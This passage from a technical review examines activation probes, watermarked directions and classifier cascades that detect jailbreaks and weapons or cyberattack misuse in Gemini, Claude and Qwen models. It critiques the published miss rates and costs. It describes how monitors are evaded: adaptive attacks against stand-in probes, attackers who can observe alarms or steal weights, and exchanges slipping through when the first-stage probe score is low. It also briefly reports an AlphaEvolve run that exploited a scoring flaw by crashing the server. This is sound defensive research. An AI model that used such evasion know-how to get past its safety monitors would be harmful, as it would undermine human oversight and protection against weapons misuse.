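*Activation watermarking* uses directions that the model didn't have before. The provider uses a secret key to generate a random direction for each of several layers, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards these directions during harmful answers and away from them during harmless ones. The method follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

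For a harmful answer, the training loss is

L = Σ_t (KL_t − λ w_t c_t).

Here c_t is the cosine similarity between the activation at token t and the secret direction, summed over the chosen layers. KL_t penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities, as in probe-guided fine-tuning. The weight w_t rises from 0 to 1 over the harmful part of the answer, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. For a harmless answer, the minus sign becomes a plus. If λw_t is 1, raising c_t from 0 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.5, so training favours the change only if it adds less than 0.5 to KL_t.

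At run time, the monitor averages the cosine similarities over the answer, giving later tokens more weight, and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold. An attacker can build their own version by the same procedure with a different key, but two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. An input's success in evading the attacker's version is therefore little evidence that it will evade the real one.

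#### How well the key worked

Aremu and colleagues used a search program to produce attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and measured the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate. In the adaptive version, the program also searched for attacks that would evade a stand-in for the monitor. For the watermark, the stand-in had the wrong key.

| Monitor | Missed, ordinary attack | Missed, adaptive attack |
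|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The result for the ordinary probe fits the argument about copies. Practising on another probe trained on the same model raised the attacker's evasion rate from 75% to 93%. Practising on the wrong key gave an average evasion rate of 37%, and the rates for individual pairs of keys ranged from 24% to 59%.

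A stronger attacker might look for inputs that evade many keys at once. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates evaded four different keys, and 6 of those 16 (38%) also evaded a fifth. Evading four keys therefore gave no clear advantage against a new one, although the sample is small and the margin of error runs from 18% to 61%.

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the 37%, but their table also shows that the watermark missed 68% of harmful answers when the attacker ignored it. Since an attacker is free to ignore the monitor, the higher figure is more realistic for this search program. If we compare the more successful attack on each monitor, the watermark's advantage shrinks to 68% against 88–93%, though the two tests selected their prompts differently and may not be strictly comparable. The secret key seems to stop attackers from improving with practice, but the monitor still misses many attacks that were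 not designed to evade it.

The watermark did better against some other ordinary attacks. Across three collections of ready-made jailbreaks, it missed between 34% and 67% of harmful answers. It had the lowest miss rate of the four monitors in two of the collections, but in the third it missed 46% while the ordinary probe missed 33%.

Fine-tuning the watermark into the model changed its scores on seven benchmarks by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points, with the largest drop on a programming test. An ordinary probe doesn't affect these scores because it doesn't change the model. Replacing a compromised key would also require fine-tuning the model again.

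#### Attackers the test leaves out

The attackers in these tests had unlimited computing power and could send the deployed model as many requests as they liked, but they never learned whether the monitor had raised an alarm. That assumption is reasonable for a provider that silently records alarms for later review. It would not hold for one that stops a harmful answer midway, because the interruption reveals the monitor's decision. Closing an account also reveals it, but more slowly. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the detector in this way.

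They also count the attacker as beaten once a single harmful answer raises an alarm. But at a 1% false-positive rate, most alarms in a large service would be false, so the service could hardly ban everyone who caused one. An attacker could probably set off a few alarms and keep trying.

The tests also leave out attackers who can see inside the deployed model. Fine-tuning separates harmful and harmless answers along the secret directions, so someone who stole the fine-tuned weights could probably recover those directions with a difference in means. The key therefore protects a provider with a public original model only if the fine-tuned copy stays private. A company that has never released its model already has some of this protection, because outsiders have no copy on which to train a stand-in probe.

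## Google's misuse probes for Gemini

Google keeps Gemini's weights private and runs misuse probes on versions of the model that the public can use. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind these probes, which are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Attackers and defenders often ask for similar things. A question about how a famous breach worked may come from a student, and a request to find weaknesses in code may come from the programmer who wrote it. Such requests also resemble everyday requests for programming help, which are far more common.

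The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at a layer halfway through the model. They read only the activations for the user's input, so they can flag a request before the model answers it but can't detect an answer that turns harmful partway through.

The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attack conversations with several messages each. The researchers tested the probes on nine datasets that shared no prompts with the training data. Two of these contain long prompts that combine a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

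### Combining scores over a long prompt

A probe has to turn the activations x_1, …, x_n of a prompt's n tokens into one score. The *mean linear probe* scores each token with a learned vector w and takes the average:

f_mean = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j.

The other main designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a shorter vector y_j. An *attention probe* has several heads, each with two learned vectors. The vector v_h gives each token a score, and q_h determines how much that score counts in the average:

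f_attention = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j) (v_h · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j) ].

A *MultiMax probe* drops the weights and takes the highest token score from each head:

f_MultiMax = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j).

The design that the researchers selected for further tests, the *rolling attention probe*, computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. For one head,

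f_rolling = max_t [ Σ_j exp(q · y_j) (v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j) ], with j running from t − 9 to t.

Suppose a prompt has ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. The threshold is 0, and the attention probe gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. The table shows the scores for a 40-token prompt and a 100,000-token prompt that both contain these ten harmful tokens.

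| Rule | 40 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 4.98 | −0.45 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Ten-token window | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Attention weights only delay the dilution that affects the mean. With enough harmless tokens, even a weight of 1,000 is too small.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, which is that longer harmless prompts are more likely to trigger the probe. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of triggering it, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Averaging over a window helps. If one stray token scores 5 and the other nine in the window score −1, the plain average is −0.4. But attention weights can undo this protection. If the stray token gets 1,000 times the weight of each of its neighbours, the weighted average is 4.9.

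None of these designs needs to reprocess the prompt as it grows. Kramár and colleagues show that each head of an attention probe has to store only its current average A and the total weight Z so far. When a token with score s and weight u arrives, Z increases by u, and then A moves u/Z of the way towards s. A rolling probe also has to store the last ten tokens and the highest window score so far.

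### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

To choose thresholds and compare detectors, the researchers combined the error rates on different datasets into a single number:

E = Σ_i w_i e_i / Σ_i w_i.

The error rate e_i is the false-positive rate for a harmless dataset and the false-negative rate for an attack dataset. The weight w_i is 50 for ordinary traffic, 5 for attacks and 2 for harmless requests about security. The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimise E on validation data, which came from different sources than the test data.

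A rise of 0.1 percentage points in false alarms on one ordinary dataset therefore counts the same as a rise of one point in misses on one attack dataset. The weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, the first change would add about 1,000 false alarms and the second would let through one more attack, so one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

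Kramár and colleagues raised the weight given to attacks from 1 to 5 because the original weight produced few false alarms but extremely high miss rates. For the selected probe, the change raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. It cut misses from 10.0% to 3.0% on long attacks and from 69.6% to 42.5% on the hardest attack set.

### Results on the nine datasets

The first table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector missed. The "known jailbreaks" are the short attacks with publicly available jailbreak techniques applied, and the "red-team" attacks are requests that another model rewrote to disguise them. For the rows marked "maximum when tested", the researchers trained the probe with one rule and switched to the MultiMax rule for testing. The running-average probe, which Cunningham and colleagues proposed, gives equal weight to each new token score and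 the previous average, then takes the highest average reached. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro serve here as external classifiers.

| Detector | Short | Long | Several messages | Known jailbreaks | Red-team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
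| Attention, maximum when tested | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Rolling attention, maximum when tested | 8.1 | 1.7 | 22.0 | 3.6 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 |

The second gives the share of harmless prompts that each detector flagged, followed by the published weighted error, also in per cent.

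| Detector | Ordinary, short | Ordinary, long | Security, short | Security, several messages | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 1.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 6.18 |
| Running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 75.4 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 3.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.38 |
| Attention, maximum when tested | 1.9 | 44.0 | 17.5 | 70.5 | 21.93 |
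| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 2.64 |
| Rolling attention, maximum when tested | 0.5 | 1.9 | 12.8 | 11.5 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 2.21 |

#### Long prompts

The attention probe did little better than the mean linear probe on long attacks, missing 87.9% of them. The selected probe missed only 3.0%, although the researchers trained it entirely on short prompts. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut its misses to 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources. The activations for the long prompts don't fit in the processors' memory, so the system has to keep moving them in and out.

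The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 230 long attacks, so the difference between 3.0% and 1.3% is roughly four attacks. On this evidence, the solution that needs less compute is nearly as good.

Kramár and colleagues propose the maximum to fix attention probes that raise too many false alarms on long prompts. In their results, however, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed most of the attacks. Replacing its average with a maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44.0% of harmless long prompts, and a MultiMax probe with more heads flagged 82.1% of them. The ten-token window avoided most of these false alarms and still caught nearly all the attacks.

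#### Conversations and known jailbreaks

The selected probe still missed 26.3% of attacks that develop over several messages, about twice as many as Flash. Two other probes missed far fewer, but they flagged more than 70% of harmless conversations about security. The training data contained only 41 of these multi-message attacks, so the probes had little chance to learn when a conversation about security becomes a request for an attack. The test for false alarms was also small. The percentages are consistent with 61 harmless conversations, so the selected probe's false-alarm rate of 11.5% would mean seven false alarms.

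The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. This low rate reflects the choice of design more than the performance of probes in general, because the mean linear probe missed 70.5%. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels account for some of the remaining errors, but they consider all their detectors far from robust.

#### Ordinary traffic

The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, which would mean about 7,000 false alarms in the same example service. If it caught 91 of the 100 attacks, as its results on short attacks suggest, about one alarm in 78 would be correct. The false-positive rate on all traffic may be lower, because the test used only programming prompts, which are the ordinary prompts most like requests about security. The validation data for ordinary traffic contained no programming prompts, so the threshold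 was not adjusted to them.

#### Comparison with the language models

The fourth version of the paper says that the rolling attention probe with a maximum at test time "outperforms all LLMs", but the probe's published error is 2.50%, higher than Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%. The introduction's claim of "comparable performance" fits these figures better. The stronger claim may be left over from an earlier draft, because under the older weighting the selected probe did beat both models, with an error of 0.88% compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

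The published weighted errors are also hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to the nine published rates gives 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the rolling probe with a maximum and 4.1% for Pro. These differ from the published errors, which must therefore have been calculated with a different selection or weighting of the datasets than the formula gives. Flash has the lowest error of the three in both sets of figures.

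The metric also puts the language models at a slight disadvantage. Each probe has an adjustable threshold, which the researchers set to minimise the weighted error, while Flash and Pro only return a verdict. The researchers tried eight other prompts for Flash and Pro. Compared with the original prompt, some reduced false alarms and others reduced misses, but none reduced both.

Chance in training also affects the probes' results. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, which typically lowered the test error by only 0.3 percentage points. Changing the design reduced error much more. A typical mean linear probe had an error of 6.4%, compared with 2.7% for a typical rolling attention probe.

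### Red-teaming with another Gemini model

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the red-team set by rewriting each short attack to make its purpose harder to recognise. Because rewriting can accidentally make a harmful request harmless, another model compared the answer to each rewritten request with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the detector and the answer was at least as harmful as the answer to the original.

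The selected probe missed 42.5% of the red-team set, compared with 20.7% for Flash. Taking a maximum at test time reduced the rolling probe's misses to 23.0% but nearly doubled its false alarms on short security requests. The researchers did not choose this version for their main tests because its results varied much more between training runs.

Kramár and colleagues call this dataset "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini wrote each attack in a single attempt, without feedback on how the probe had responded to earlier ones. They had first tried a more adaptive procedure, in which the attacking model had up to ten attempts and was told after each one whether the attack had got past the detector and whether the answer was harmful. They ran this procedure 20 times for each of 100 requests.

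They compared the results with simply repeating the first attempt. If M of N first attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of T independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − M/N)^T.

If 4 of 20 first attempts at a request succeed, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. Across the 100 requests, repetition did better on average than the procedure with feedback. A variant that showed the attacker successful and failed attacks from other runs did only negligibly better than repetition.

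This probably reflects the attacking model's limited ability to learn from feedback, since the attackers in the tests by Aremu and colleagues did improve by practising on a copy of an ordinary probe. AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best, found better instructions even for Google's attacker, raising the success rate of single attempts from 20% to 26%. Some early runs instead exploited a flaw in the scoring by producing attacks so long that the server crashed. The scoring counted the missing reply as a success until the researchers corrected it.

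Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and cite an argument that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. They present the probes as one safeguard to combine with others, including measures aimed at individual users.

### A cascade with two thresholds

Flash makes fewer errors than the probe on some datasets and more on others, so a cascade of the two can do better than either alone. Google's version uses two thresholds, so that Flash checks only the prompts about which the probe is uncertain:

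- If the probe's score is at most τ₁, the prompt counts as harmless.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, Flash decides.
- If the score is at least τ₂, the prompt counts as an attack.

With τ₁ = 0.2 and τ₂ = 0.9, for instance, a prompt scoring 0.5 goes to Flash. A prompt scoring 0.95 counts as an attack immediately, which saves a call to Flash but means Flash can't correct a false alarm. An attacker who can lower the probe's score below 0.2 avoids both detectors.

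To find good thresholds, the researchers start with Flash classifying every prompt. They then switch the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts to the probe and calculate how each switch changes the weighted error. Switches at the low end don't affect those at the high end, so an algorithm can work out the two ends separately and start with the switches that add the least error. Some switches reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

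An operator can also choose randomly between two pairs of thresholds. Suppose one pair sends 2% of prompts to Flash and has an error of 2.0%, while another sends 10% and has an error of 1.6%. Using each half the time would send 6% to Flash, with an error of 1.8%. Mixing can help an operator meet a particular budget, but the error can never be lower than that of the better pair. It also weakens security, because an attacker could resubmit a request until it happens to get the more favourable pair.

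A cascade, in which the probe passes some prompts to Flash, had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Almost all of the cascade's cost comes from the prompts passed to Flash, because the probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language model. The researchers say in one place that the setting with the lowest error sends 8% of prompts to Flash, and in an appendix that it sends about 3%. If all prompts cost the same to check, sending 8% would cost about one twelfth as much as Flash alone, so the figure of one fiftieth presumably belongs to a different setting. Sending more prompts to Flash than in the lowest-error setting increased the error. Flash was a better second detector than the more expensive Pro at every level of cost.

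The size of the improvement is uncertain. Most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution in ranking the methods. A probe's interval reflects how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 versions and kept the best, while a language model's interval reflects the error from testing on a limited number of prompts. The probe intervals leave out this second source of error, so they are probably too narrow. The researchers also produced the cascade curves by trying thresholds directly on the test data. They think this does little harm because they vary only one parameter, but the lowest point on such a curve still tends to look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

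### Searching for probe designs automatically

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to look for better probes. It started from an attention probe and generated and tested about 2,500 designs. Early in the run, it found a version of MultiMax that learns a weight for each head. The final design adjusts the token scores with learned gates and uses both the highest and lowest scores.

AlphaEvolve's final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected rolling probe. It had fewer false alarms on short ordinary prompts (0.1%) and missed fewer red-team attacks (27.6%), but it missed 11.3% of known jailbreaks. When the researchers simulated repeating the whole training and selection process, the rolling probe beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time, so the two are effectively tied.

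Kramár and colleagues report that the search closed about half the gap between the original attention probe and a perfect one. The gain in the main results is smaller, from 3.53% to 2.53%, or about 28% of the way to zero. They attribute part of the apparent early progress to designs that scored well by luck, a problem they reduced by training each design from several random starting points.

The final design's weights were trained only on short prompts, as the paper says, but the search used errors on long prompts to decide which designs to keep. Its good result on long prompts is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than the rolling probe's.

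To see whether the designs work elsewhere, the researchers tested them on 12 tasks unrelated to cyberattacks, such as judging whether a statement is true, using activations from the open model Gemma 2 9B. Each task's training and test data came from the same source. AlphaEvolve's designs and the ordinary attention probe both had a median AUROC of about 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression. An ordinary attention probe is therefore good enough when the inputs resemble the training data. The new designs are useful mainly for inputs unlike the training data, such as long prompts.

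### Security work and later Gemini models

Even the best of these detectors regularly flag legitimate security work. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security requests, and Flash flagged 14.1%. Google accepts these rates for a general service because its metric gives such errors little weight, but they are a serious inconvenience for people who do security work all day.

Google released a later model, Gemini 4 Argon, first to a selected group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Vetting bases part of the decision on who is asking, which helps when an attacker and a defender could send the same request. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the coverage of the model's cybersecurity safeguards separately from their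 robustness to jailbreaks. The distinction mattered for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks as originally written and 42.5% of the red-team set.

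## Anthropic's probe and classifier cascade

Anthropic also screens conversations with a probe backed by a language model. The system checks both users' requests and the answers they get, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed the design between early 2025 and January 2026, and paid people to try to break four successive versions.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

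*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described two external classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it at any token. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Language models used the rules to write harmful and harmless training examples, then translated, paraphrased and disguised them. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the rules and generates new data.

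The main target was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. An attack that works only occasionally would not help such a person much.

In the first test of Anthropic's classifiers, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody got all ten with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute.

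Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports a week-long public trial. Four participants or teams got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. Participants got automatic feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough to count, an advantage that real attackers lack.

### Reusing the model's activations

To save compute, Cunningham and colleagues tried in 2025 to replace the external classifier with calculations on the guarded model's activations. They studied only requests, which make up most of the text a model processes.

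A probe that took a running average of its token scores did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. So did a probe that read the activations at the end of a fixed question, added after the text, about whether the text was harmful. Retraining a copy of the model's final layer worked better, matching a classifier a quarter of the model's size, but it took more compute than a probe.

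The researchers also tried these detectors as the first stage of a cascade. The running-average probe and the retrained layer each reduced the compute required more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the large second-stage classifier alone. The two stages made different mistakes, so the first cleared some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

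The 2025 study suggested that the first stage's score could also count towards the final decision, and this became part of the later design. It warned that attackers might need to fool only the weak first stage.

### Judging requests and answers together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) introduced the next version. Further testing had shown that classifying requests and answers separately failed when attackers split or disguised harmful content so that neither looked harmful by itself.

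They replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*. It checks the request, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time using the whole conversation as context. It can therefore classify an innocent-looking answer as harmful because of the question before it. The classifier stores its earlier calculations so it doesn't have to repeat them for each batch.

This needed no new training method, because the existing request classifier worked well when it went on to process the answer too. It was larger than the old answer classifier, so the safeguards used 50% more compute.

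Disguising an exchange also tends to make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that had got past the older classifiers. The gap between the two disguised scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the model's accuracy less.

### Training a probe on whole conversations

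To reduce compute further, Anthropic built a cascade of two external classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. It then replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

For each token t, the probe joins the activations from every layer of the guarded model into one vector, ψ_t. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, this vector has 188,416 numbers, and scoring it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

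Each token's score is z_t = w · ψ_t + b. During training, the method averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

The averaging keeps a single stray token from making the text look harmful. Attack success was lowest with windows of about 16 tokens and rose with much shorter or longer ones. When the probe is in use, it replaces the window with a running average because that requires storing only one number.

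The harder problem is that each training conversation has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to classify the exchange at every token, using only the text so far. The Safety Polytope's training data had a similar fault, because every token in a harmful answer counted as unsafe.

Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless questions about laboratory safety. One then turns into a request for help with a weapon, and the other stays harmless. A transformer computes each activation only from the current token and earlier ones, so the activations during the shared opening are identical. The probe must therefore give the opening the same score in both conversations, although one is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless". If every token counts equally, the loss is lowest when that score is a 50% probability of harm, so training pushes the probe towards it even though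 the opening questions are harmless.

The *softmax-weighted loss* avoids this by giving more weight to tokens with higher scores:

L = Σ_t u_t ℓ_t, with u_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ).

Here ℓ_t is the usual loss for a logistic probe, which is −ln p_t for a harmful conversation and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, where p_t is the probability that corresponds to z̄_t. The constant τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

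In this simplified example, each conversation has two positions, the opening and the ending. The harmful ending scores +4 and the harmless one −4. The table gives the total loss over both conversations for two possible scores on the opening.

| Score on the shared opening | Probability of harm | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −4 | 2% | 2.04 | 0.04 |

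Training with equal weights pushes the probe towards the wrong answer for the opening, 50%, while softmax weights push it towards the right one. With softmax weights, the opening has only about 0.03% of the weight in the harmful conversation, so the probe can score it as harmless while barely increasing the loss, and still learn from the harmful ending.

The weighting also penalises confident false alarms. In a harmless conversation, a position that scores +4 has nearly 3,000 times the weight of one that scores −4. This suits a detector that can stop an answer partway, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

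The drawback, as He and colleagues found with probes of this type, is that a few technical terms close together can decide the verdict.

### Results on recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, none of whom had contributed to the training data. They set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot chats.

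The probe's attack success rate was about 1.4% when it used activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Using fewer layers raised the rate, as did removing either the smoothing or the softmax weights. The probe did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5.

The 1.4% is the share of all attacks in which the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged it. Attacks that the model refused count towards the total, which makes the figure lower than the share of harmful answers that the probe missed. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged any part of the answer, even if the model had already written something harmful. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the success rate look too low. The attacks were recordings, so nobody had adjusted them to get past this probe.

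The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, though the paper gives no figures. Setting the threshold on WildChat would not prevent this, because a detector that rarely raises false alarms on everyday conversation can still wrongly flag many questions from chemists.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger external classifier stopped more attacks than either alone. It also stopped more than averaging the scores of the larger and smaller external classifiers, which takes more compute. This is probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's scores were. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same attacks.

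The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same data they reported results on, which would normally exaggerate the benefit. This probably matters little here, because equal weights did almost as well.

### How the two scores decide

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If its score passes a threshold, the external classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the scores:

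final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These are the raw scores z, before conversion to probabilities. Anthropic has not published its thresholds, so the example below assumes that the system sends an exchange to the classifier if its probe score is above −1 and blocks it if its final score is above 0.

| Probe score | Classifier score | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
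| 2 | 1 | 1.55 | Blocked |
| 2 | −4 | −0.70 | Allowed |
| 3 | −2 | 0.75 | Blocked |
| −3 | Would have been 6 | None | Allowed without a second check |

In the second row, the classifier corrects the probe's false alarm, as it might when a toxicology student asks a question. In the third, the classifier also rates the exchange as harmless, but not confidently enough to outweigh the probe. Some of the probe's false alarms on science can therefore remain after the second stage.

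The fourth row shows the weakness described in the 2025 study. If this exchange had reached the classifier, its final score would have been 1.05 and the system would have blocked it. Unlike Google's two-threshold cascade, this one never blocks an exchange on the probe's score alone, but both let an exchange through if that score is low enough.

Each detector's influence depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight (0.55 or 0.45). If the classifier's scores typically ranged from −10 to 10 and the probe's from −3 to 3, the classifier would determine most results despite the similar weights.

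### Cost and refusals

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a *shadow deployment*, meaning that it scored conversations without affecting what users saw. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the external classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, one refusal in five would be correct.

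The table compares the four systems, with the computing cost of the first set to 100.

| System | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute compares the production system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the original pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. The probe accounts for only part of this, as the researchers credit a threefold reduction to an updated external classifier alone.

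The published figures imply that using a probe as the first stage cuts the cascade's compute about eightfold. Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In the cascade of external classifiers, the first stage used a third of a unit on every exchange and passed about 10% of exchanges to the larger classifier, for an average of 0.43 units per exchange. With the probe, the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for an average of 0.055 units.

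Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% total compute overhead if it guarded Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less compute to run, because the external classifier's compute would stay the same.

The same article overstates the improvement by describing the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The original figure was an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and was not statistically significant. When the researchers rebuilt the original design for the 2026 comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is closer to a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the production system does.

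### Counting the vulnerabilities

In the red-teaming programmes, participants tried to find one strategy that would get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it gave at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards did. They called an attack a *high-risk vulnerability* if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from the counts, assuming for simplicity that each attempt has the same small, independent chance of finding a vulnerability.

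| System | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) |
| Cascade of external classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) |

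The production system had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust, but the counts are too small to show a difference between the last three systems. Those three had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were equally robust, the expected counts would be 1.8, 4.6 and 1.6, and the actual counts were 2, 5 and 1. If the production system had the same vulnerability rate as the cascade before it, there would be a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

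There is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helped. Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in the first system, in fewer attempts than they made on the other three combined. If all four systems were equally robust, the first would do this badly 4–5% of the time.

Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers. The guarded models also differed, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much between the first two systems. For the last two, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and changed the payments to reward universal jailbreaks more. These changes should make an average attempt more dangerous, so they may hide some real improvement. Attempts by the same person also aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table suggests.

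The time taken to find vulnerabilities is also inconclusive. The one attack on the production system took 30 hours to find, which the paper notes is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But a minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises, and the production system had only one. The average for the cascade of external classifiers was 33 hours.

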